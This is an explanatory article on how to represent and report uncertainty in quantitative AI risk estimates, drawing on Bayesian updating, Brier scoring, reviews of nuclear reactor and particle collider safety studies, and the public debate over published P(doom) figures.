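# How to represent and report uncertainty in quantitative AI risk estimates

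## What a risk estimate says and what a single number leaves out

A quantitative AI risk estimate is a numerical judgment of how likely an AI system is to cause some harm and how serious that harm would be. AI developers, academic researchers, forecasters and government bodies all make such estimates, which can inform decisions about releasing a system, regulating it or insuring against the damage. The public mostly sees the results as a probability ("10%"), a grade ("B+") or a word ("low"). A point estimate is a single number given without any statement of how far off it could be. Its evidential basis is the data, arguments, assumptions and judgments behind it. Two people can give the same point estimate on very different evidence, and readers can't tell this from the number alone.

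### Scenario, probability and harm

A widely used definition of risk comes from nuclear safety work. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it happened. They defined risk as the complete list of answers, each written as a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it would do.

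Many people define risk as probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, yet few people would treat them alike. Paté-Cornell (2025) makes the same objection in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, arguing that a risk-averse decision maker gives the extremes more weight than an average does. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and draw a curve showing the chance of each level of damage or worse. Because the analyst is unsure where that curve lies, their full definition uses a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. For the 90% curve, the analyst is 90% confident that damage of a given size or worse happens no more often than the curve shows.

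Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the triplet to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Under the triplet, a test of what a model can do is only an input to a risk estimate. A high score for writing phishing emails, for example, does not show who would use the model, against whom, or what the victims would lose.

The probability also depends on how the analyst words the scenario. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the event "this interaction causes harm" with the event "some interaction causes harm during the year". Suppose each interaction independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. Over a million interactions, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%, and a company could honestly publish either figure.

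### Three kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains even with full knowledge of the process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. Paté-Cornell illustrates both with a die. If the die is balanced, each face has a probability of 1/6, and the uncertainty about the next throw is aleatoric. If the die may be loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty about the probability of each face. Throwing the die many times reduces the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric uncertainty about the next throw.

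Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* that a language model can refuse a prompt on one run and give a harmful answer to the same prompt on the next. An evaluator who runs each prompt once sees only one sample of the model's possible responses to it. By running prompts repeatedly, Kher and colleagues found some harmful prompts that the model they tested seldom refused.

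Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model or argument behind an estimate is right, rather than about the numbers put into it. It is also a kind of ignorance, but more data of the same sort may not reduce it. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) gives an example from toxic chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency generally assumed that carcinogens have no safe threshold when it calculated cancer risk at low doses. If a chemical does have a threshold, the calculation has the wrong form, however precise its inputs. The Council held that data cannot quantify this doubt. Where the doubt is important, it warned against reducing the risk to one number or even a range, and recommended that the agency also describe the rival assumptions in words. A comparable error is easy to make with AI. Touzet and colleagues describe a model that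 treats phishing attempts as independent trials, although real attackers learn from their failures. Such a model would underestimate the risk of an eventual breach.

Evaluators often leave out even the ordinary statistical spread. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed research on bias in hiring tools and found no estimate of variability for 75% of the results. Under a common rule for hiring, an outcome is unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's. A reader who has only the average ratio cannot tell how often a tool would break this rule. In the paper's illustration, widening the spread around an average of 85% raises the chance of an unfair outcome by more than 60%, while widening it around an average of 75% lowers the chance.

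### Two assessors who both say 10%

Two assessors, Ana and Ben, might study the same AI system and each report that it fails in 10% of uses, even though Ana has seen little evidence and Ben has seen a lot.

A probability distribution over the unknown failure rate can record the difference. The Beta distribution is convenient for rates because it covers values from 0 to 1 and has only two parameters, a and b. These work like counts of failures and successes already seen, and the mean is a/(a + b). Ana holds Beta(1, 9), as if she had seen one failure in 10 observations. Ben holds Beta(100, 900), as if he had seen 100 failures in 1,000. Both distributions have a mean of 10%.

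The prior is the distribution a person holds before taking some evidence into account, and the posterior is the one they hold afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior by multiplying the prior for each possible failure rate by the probability of the evidence at that rate, then rescaling so that the total is one. Suppose the system now passes 20 tests without a failure. The probability of passing all 20 is 82% if the true failure rate is 1%, 12% if it is 10%, and below 0.1% if it is 30%. The result therefore shifts probability towards the low rates.

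Updating a Beta prior only requires counting failures and successes. After r failures in n tests, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). Kher and colleagues apply this rule to the behavior of language models. Ana and Ben each add 20 to their count of successes.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(100, 900) |
| Mean before the tests | 10% | 10% |
| 95% interval before the tests | 0.3% to 34% | 8.2% to 11.9% |
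| Posterior after 20 tests, no failures | Beta(1, 29) | Beta(100, 920) |
| Mean after the tests | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| 95% credible interval after the tests | 0.1% to 12% | 8.1% to 11.7% |

A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, according to the posterior. Ana's estimate has fallen by two thirds and Ben's has barely moved, but neither has made a mistake. If the first test had been a failure, Ana's mean would have risen to 18% and Ben's to 10.1%.

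*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that determines the size of the move. If a prior is worth k observations and n new ones arrive, the prior has a weight of k/(k + n) in the new mean. That weight is 10/30, or a third, for Ana and 1000/1020, or 98%, for Ben.

The shared "10%" fully answers the question of how likely the next use is to fail. Ergun and colleagues split the variance of the next outcome into chance variation and uncertainty about the rate. For both assessors, the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Uncertainty about the rate makes up 9% of that total for Ana and 0.1% for Ben, but this difference wouldn't change the odds of a bet on a single use.

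On almost any other question, their answers differ. Before the tests, Ben would have estimated an 88% chance of at least one failure in 20 uses, and Ana only 69%. Ana's figure is lower because she thinks the failure rate may well be far below 10%, in which case all 20 uses would probably succeed, or far above it, in which case several would probably fail. A buyer who took "10%" from either of them and calculated the risk over 20 uses from that number alone would get Ben's 88%.

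Whether Ben is right to be so stubborn depends on where the thousand observations came from. If they are logged tests of this system, twenty more should change his estimate little. But if they are tests of last year's version, he is confident about the wrong system, and you can't tell that from the narrow interval. Ergun and colleagues likewise warn that their own method's intervals are valid only if the model behind them is correct.

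### Calibration and the Brier score

A system with a 10% failure rate will usually work on the next use, but neither success nor failure would show that the 10% estimate was right. Many forecasts together can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about a tenth of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will occur.

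Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau by the stated chance of rain and tabulated how often it rained in each group. When the forecast chance was 80% or more, it rained half the time. When it was 20% to 39%, it rained a tenth of the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecast chance was higher, but most of the forecasts were too high.

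Calibration by itself is a weak standard. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. The Brier score penalizes this failure as well as miscalibration. In its usual modern form, it is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and always saying 50% gets 0.25. Brier's original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large. On that scale, the forecaster in Brier's article scored 0.19 on ten forecasts, three of them for rainy days. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

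Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score in its modern form is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. With a true chance of 10%, stating 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, stating 0% gives 0.10 and stating 30% gives 0.13. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

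Ana and Ben would get the same score on their first forecast because both said 10%. Their scores can differ only once results come in and they update at different speeds. Ergun and colleagues tested something similar. Their program predicts how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), starting from a prior based on other public results and updating on at most 31 outcomes. They replayed the same outcomes, from 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, under priors of different weight. After 31 outcomes, the Brier score was 0.174 with a prior worth two observations and 0.192 with one worth 32. The starting mean hardly mattered when the prior was light, as means from 10% to 90% all gave scores between 0.174 and 0.175. The team had tuned its method on these same pairings, so the advantage of exactly two observations may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result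 is a reason to be cautious about heavy priors borrowed from other systems, such as Ben's if his thousand observations came from an older version.

### Why AI risk is hard to estimate

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but for the gravest AI harms there are few past events to count. Touzet and colleagues list this lack of historical data first among the sources of uncertainty. Developers also train AI models rather than assembling them from parts with specified functions, so there is no blueprint from which to calculate a failure rate. Behavior in the laboratory may not carry over to other settings, and the systems change quickly, so old measurements become outdated.

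Developers hold much of the existing evidence. Outside researchers often have no access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk assessment.

A deeper difficulty is that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. Regulators reviewing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, many possible harms have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. It concludes that probability loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the outcomes.

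Kaplan and Garrick answered this complaint from critics of reactor safety studies by adding a line to the table, "other", for everything the analyst had not thought of. By definition, no scenario of that type has yet occurred, so an analyst can apply Bayes' theorem to the record of zero events over many years, as with Ana's 20 clean tests. This works better for reactors than for AI, because it needs a long record from similar plants and a new model has none. It also provides only the probability. The third member of the triplet, the size of the harm, stays blank because nobody can estimate the damage from an event that nobody has described.

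### Falsifiable and auditable estimates

A risk estimate can be hard to falsify because the events are rare, and hard to audit because the evidence is secret. An estimate is falsifiable if we can name in advance an observation that would count strongly against it. It is auditable if an outsider can trace it to its evidence and repeat or dispute each step.

A bare "10%" does badly on both, while Ben's full distribution does much better on the first. If the system passed 100 tests without a failure, Ben would have to admit that something was wrong, since Beta(100, 900) gives such a run a probability of less than one in 20,000. Ana's Beta(1, 9) gives it 8%, so Ana would be mildly surprised and update. Ben's claim is easier to refute because it is narrower, which the 10% they share doesn't show.

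To audit Ben's estimate, an outsider would ask for the thousand observations. The National Research Council expected serious disagreement over probabilities when analysts do not explain their basis clearly and in detail, and Paté-Cornell wants analysts to reveal and discuss their data sources. In practice, an outsider may be able to audit one figure but not the next. Ergun and colleagues released code and counts that let anyone rebuild their prior exactly and replay all the public trials. However, the score from their single competition run is self-reported, and the release does not include the detailed log.

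An estimate can be falsifiable without being auditable. The rain forecasts of 1950 were falsifiable as a series, because Brier could score them using only the stated probabilities and the weather. He could have scored a forecaster working from pure hunch in the same way, but nobody could have audited that forecaster, because there would have been no steps to retrace.

The reverse case appears in a table that Kaplan and Garrick reprint from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by rail. For one shipment of 1,000 miles, the table gives the probability that at least 1,000 people receive the highest dose listed as 4.27 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 234 million. A critic who obtains the calculation behind this figure can object to any of its inputs. Experience will not settle whether the figure is right, because at that probability and one shipment a day, the average wait for such an accident would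 be more than 600,000 years. Even if the true probability were a thousand times higher, fifty years of daily shipments would probably pass without one.

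## Nuclear reactors and particle colliders: what reviewers found behind very small numbers

Figures as small as the one in the rail table have to be calculated, because counting the accidents would take 600,000 years. Outside reviewers have closely examined two well-known sets of such figures: the chance of a meltdown at an American nuclear power plant, and the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth.

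### Why reactor regulators needed probabilities

The fuel in a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if the cooling fails. Until the mid-1960s, American regulators argued that the public would be safe even then, because physical barriers, above all the sealed containment building, would hold the radioactivity in. In 1966, experts recognized that the molten core of a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue from probability, saying that a serious accident was possible but very unlikely.

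In 1957, when nobody thought it possible to estimate the probability of a large reactor accident, a government study put an upper limit on the damage one could cause. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, declared the worst class of accident too improbable to consider, without giving a probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator in 1975, later attributed that conclusion to "generally stated safety considerations".

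*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a March 1972 meeting between Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, and Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineering professor whom the agency had recruited to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major accident. The agency's motives were partly promotional, and a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission history acknowledges that officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. The work took three years, cost about four million dollars, and appeared as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number.

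### How event trees and fault trees work

No commercial reactor of the kind under study had melted down, so Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of parts. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, then splits at each safety system into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

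A fault tree gives the probability that a system fails. It starts from the failed system and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could have caused it. An "and" joins failures that must all happen to cause the result, and an "or" joins failures that can each cause it alone.

Suppose a plant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a major pipe break. Its emergency cooling has two pumps and one power supply, and it fails if both pumps fail or the power fails. Each pump fails one time in 100 and the power supply one time in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000, so the cooling fails about one time in 5,000. The event tree multiplies this by the chance of a pipe break and gives a core melt about once in five million years.

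Now suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a fire. The cooling then fails about one time in 850, and a melt becomes six times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Such failures are the main danger in multiplying small probabilities, because no one can detect them from the failure record of a single pump.

Rasmussen's team screened thousands of accident paths in this way. It then estimated deaths using 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data. Touzet and colleagues adapt both kinds of tree to AI, and a model of AI-assisted cybercrime described later uses the same methods.

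### What the study claimed

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance each year of a melt somewhere in the country. The study estimated that the most likely melt would kill nobody. It put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people or more at one in a million across all 100 plants, and compared this to the chance of a meteor killing as many in an American city. A person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was estimated at one in five billion, against one in two million for lightning.

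Notes under the charts gave the uncertainty as a factor of about five either way for the probabilities and four for the number of deaths.

These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. The study explained that it had no figures for the long-term effects of fires, dam failures and other disasters. Leaving out later deaths still made reactors look safer. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the study's own figures imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

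The regulator's staff had reviewed a draft. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing thought parts of the consequence calculation were optimistic but agreed that the risk was very low. When the study was published, the Commission called it a "realistic assessment" and announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

### What the Lewis group found

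Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the Commission with misgivings about the study, especially its Executive Summary. In 1977 the Commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged event trees and fault trees sound but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. The study's team had probably underrated operators' ability to improvise in an accident, which made the risk look larger, but it had also treated common-cause failures inadequately, which may have made the risk look smaller.

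The most damaging example from Lewis and colleagues concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The team they reviewed needed the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail, and tests had put the failure rate of a single rod at one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail one time in a trillion. If one rod failure in 100 makes the other two fail as well, all three fail one time in a million. The team multiplied these two results and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average gives one in two million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They wanted analysts with so little data to give bounds and no point estimate.

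The error looked smaller for the shutdown system as a whole. Inspectors had found one such system out of order in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. The reviewers used this record to derive a failure probability four to five times the study's figure.

A fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were meant to be independent. Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire and put the chance that it would have led to a meltdown at one in 300. Part of the calculation concerned four relief valves that failed after five and a half hours because their shared tank of compressed air had run out. The team treated the failure as random, with a constant rate, and found a 63% chance that it could have come sooner. The reviewers observed that the same reasoning would give a car that had just covered 250 miles on one tank a 15% chance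 of covering 500 on the next. They were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the overall risk as the team had concluded.

The team studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. In one of the reactors studied, an automatic pump shutoff cut the calculated chance of one kind of meltdown by a factor of ten, but many of the other 98 had no such shutoff.

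Some readers also took the study's medians for averages. The team nearly always used log-normal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, so the average lies above the median. If the median is one in 20,000 and the 90% range is a factor of five either way, the average is about one in 12,000. If the range is a factor of 30 either way, the average rises to about one in 2,400 for the same median. Error bounds that are too narrow therefore make the average risk look too small.

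The full report was nearly a foot thick, and the reviewers found it very hard to follow any calculation through it. Most of the public and most policymakers read only the Executive Summary, which Lewis and colleagues called "a poor description of the contents of the report". They thought its tone was soothing, and that it underemphasized the uncertainties and did not show the full consequences of an accident.

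### What the regulator withdrew

On January 18, 1979, the Commission's chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). In it, the Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the study's method, known as probabilistic risk assessment, where the data were good enough.

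Staff could still use the study's figures to compare designs if they considered the reviewers' criticisms, but they could not make the figures the principal basis for a regulatory decision. The distinction makes sense because an error that affects two designs equally, such as making both figures ten times too low, does not change which design ranks as safer. The comparison can be wrong if the analyst has left out something that affects only one design, such as a greater vulnerability to fire.

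Four days after the withdrawal, Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, asked the other commissioners to state briefly and publicly their basis for licensing reactors. He expected the statement to rely heavily on the safety record, but the Lewis group had counted only about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. Even if the true rate were one core melt per 100 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 300.

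### Whether a flawed calculation helped

Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A routine disturbance shut the reactor down, a relief valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and operators cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified routine disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk. The Lewis group had complained in 1978 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect that finding. In a history written later, the Commission credits the accident with rescuing the study from irrelevance.

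The accident gave weaker support to the headline probability. The chance of at least one melt in, say, 400 reactor-years is 2% if melts occur once per 20,000 reactor-years, and nearly 10% at the upper end of the stated error band, one per 4,000. A single partial melt does not refute the headline figure, but it fits better with the wider error bounds the reviewers had asked for.

Defenders of quantification often argue that even a poor calculation helps, because critics can attack its assumptions one at a time. The control-rod dispute supports this argument. Lewis and colleagues noted that the control-rod calculation drew the most anger because it was mathematically well defined, while arguments over vaguer matters tended to end with each side calling the other wrong. The trees also led to repairs. They showed that much of the melt risk in one type of reactor came from a problem with a check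 valve, which the affected plants had dealt with by 1978.

But critics can only challenge assumptions they can find, and the report's length and obscurity hampered reviewers. The Lewis group described part of the Commission's staff as having at worst a "siege mentality" that kept it defending the control-rod figure. Correction took more than three years and required pressure from Congress and a panel with a year to work, and even that panel could not supply a better number. The report's benefits came from its detailed trees, but most readers saw only the comparison with meteors, which contained nothing they could check.

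### Six levels of treating uncertainty

In the 1996 article *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell sorted the ways of handling uncertainty into six levels. The history of reactor safety includes an example of each.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard, without numbers | The 1971 dismissal of the worst accidents |
| 1 | The worst case | The 1957 limit on damage |
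| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The upper bound on control-rod failure |
| 3 | A best estimate | One melt per 20,000 reactor-years |
| 4 | One curve, showing the chance of each level of harm | The 1975 charts of deaths |
| 5 | A family of curves, showing doubt about the curve itself | The 1990 successor study |

A higher level takes more work, and Paté-Cornell did not think every decision justified it. It can also mislead when data are missing. For the control rods, the Lewis group's advice amounted to moving down from level 3 to level 2.

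The successor study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and carried the uncertainties through to the final results. It also received much more review. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a committee of American and foreign experts to examine the methods and conclusions. The American Nuclear Society and the Commission's standing safety committee also reviewed drafts before the Commission approved publication in December 1990. The Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment, so it does not decide safety questions on a low number alone.

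The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the Commission required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations. The group also said the calculations covered only damage to the reactor core and left out the spent fuel in storage pools.

### Colliders and the chance that the argument is wrong

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Some critics feared that the collisions could create a black hole, or a form of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar and often more violent collisions throughout the universe, and the Moon and stars have survived them. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, one analysis based on this argument put the risk from strange matter below two in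 a billion per year of operation. Other figures were far smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist and co-author of a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a figure like this is the probability of disaster on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters for a decision is then

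P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of that. Suppose a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk if it is wrong is also one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

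The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the stated figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million, so a smaller figure from an equally reliable argument gives no more reassurance.

With these inputs, an estimate of 10% would hardly change. But arguments about AI are much less secure than arguments in physics. If the argument behind a 10% estimate has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 40% if it is wrong, the total risk is 25%. If the risk is instead 1% when the argument is wrong, the total is 5.5%.

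### How often careful arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on the chance of a flaw. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this range is closer to a minimum for the share of papers with flaws, although physics may have a lower error rate than medicine.

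"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A calculation error, a mix-up between metric and imperial units, led to the loss of a Mars probe in 1999. Errors of theory and model are cases of structural uncertainty, but a calculation error can make an estimate wrong even when the model is right.

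The strange-matter analysis needed about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

The broader cosmic-ray argument had a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The episode shows that experts can miss a serious gap in an important safety argument, but also that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is a reason not to set the risk in the second term too high.

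### The objection that the inputs are guesses

A critic can fairly say that Ord and colleagues have replaced a calculation with two guesses. Retraction rates give a rough idea of the chance that the calculation is flawed, but there is hardly any evidence about how large the risk is if it is flawed. They concede that we have very little idea of this second number. When the stated risk is one in a billion, the final estimate depends heavily on both.

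| Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in a billion |

Taking the one-in-a-billion figure at face value also involves a guess, because it assumes that the possibility of a flawed argument adds almost nothing to the risk. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be well below one in a million, an assumption that safety reports seldom defend.

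Ord and colleagues also use the formula in reverse to find what someone would have to believe to accept the Large Hadron Collider's risk. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of the collider destroying the Earth if the argument were wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument.

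The paper applies the same doubt to its own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is mistaken and readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the stated figure of one in a billion.

The reply is a good objection to the one-in-a-billion figure, but it does not establish the one-in-a-million figure, which is an illustration and no more reliable than its inputs. The National Research Council accepted that subjective probabilities could usefully convey scientists' judgments to decision makers, but warned that they are difficult to assess. An honest safety report could give the calculated figure, label it as conditional on the argument, and state separately how likely its authors think a flaw is and why.

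Another objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. This is correct for mid-range estimates, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by far more. Some critics also worry that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it.

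### Adding independent arguments

The Lewis group had examined a similar formula in the reactor study, which averaged the failure probability over several models, weighted by how likely each was to be right. They accepted the formula but pointed out that it requires a complete list of models. Rasmussen's team had used only two for the control rods. The "not A" in the collider formula completes the list by covering every way the argument could be wrong, but nobody knows how to calculate the risk in that case.

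A second argument can make that term smaller. Steven Giddings and Mangano did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, without giving a probability of disaster. They argued that any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If black holes were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

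If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong and fail independently, both are wrong only one time in a million. But arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together, just as one fire can disable two pumps.

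## Probabilities of human extinction from AI

Physicists could use billions of years of cosmic ray collisions to assess the danger from particle colliders, but no comparable record exists for estimating the chance that AI will kill everyone. A few analysts calculate this chance by multiplying the estimated probabilities of a series of steps, but most published figures are one person's judgment. People in the AI industry call such a figure P(doom), short for "probability of doom".

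### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Jacob Coxon, a colleague who was leaving the company, wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous. Newspapers, technology sites and bloggers soon covered both posts.

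Some of them changed the forecast. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both the "more than" and the ten years, but the headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030. The journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made the same mistake a few lines after quoting Hubinger correctly. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over the decade would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. A reader who started from 10% by 2030 and assumed the same yearly risk until 2036 would get 22%, about twice Hubinger's minimum.

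Estimates from other well-known people varied widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gave no number but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer and a Nobel laureate, said 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

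### The case against publishing a number

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that when a head of alignment science says "10%", most people take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates, by contrast, had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biology. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but objects to announcing them to an audience that will assume they came from data or a model. Researchers can explain how things might go wrong, and warn people, without giving a percentage.

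Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view, an agreed method of calculation would not help, because there is nothing to put into the equations. Averaging many hunches only produces another hunch, and the public has to trust the forecaster's reputation.

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that even an accurate figure would be much use. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfect forecast of total demand, they would not have known what to build. Similarly, a government that accepts a P(doom) of 10% still doesn't know whether to guard against engineered viruses or to restrict what AI agents may do unsupervised.

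### The case for publishing one

Defenders of numerical estimates point out that the alternative is usually a vague word. An official who hears that a risk is "serious" cannot tell whether the speaker means 1% or 30%, and two advisers who both use the word may not notice that they disagree. Governments also act on some view of the risk even if nobody states it, since deciding to do nothing assumes that the risk is tolerable. Once someone states that view as a probability, others can challenge it and check whether it changes with new evidence.

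The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety while still unsure how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers claims to be far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, or 0.1% of the world's population.

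That argument doesn't depend on a precise P(doom). A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves the same expected number of lives whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. But if the total risk is only 0.1%, the mathematicians would have to eliminate it entirely. How much they could reduce the risk is also a guess. If they can remove only a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected saving falls to about 800,000 lives.

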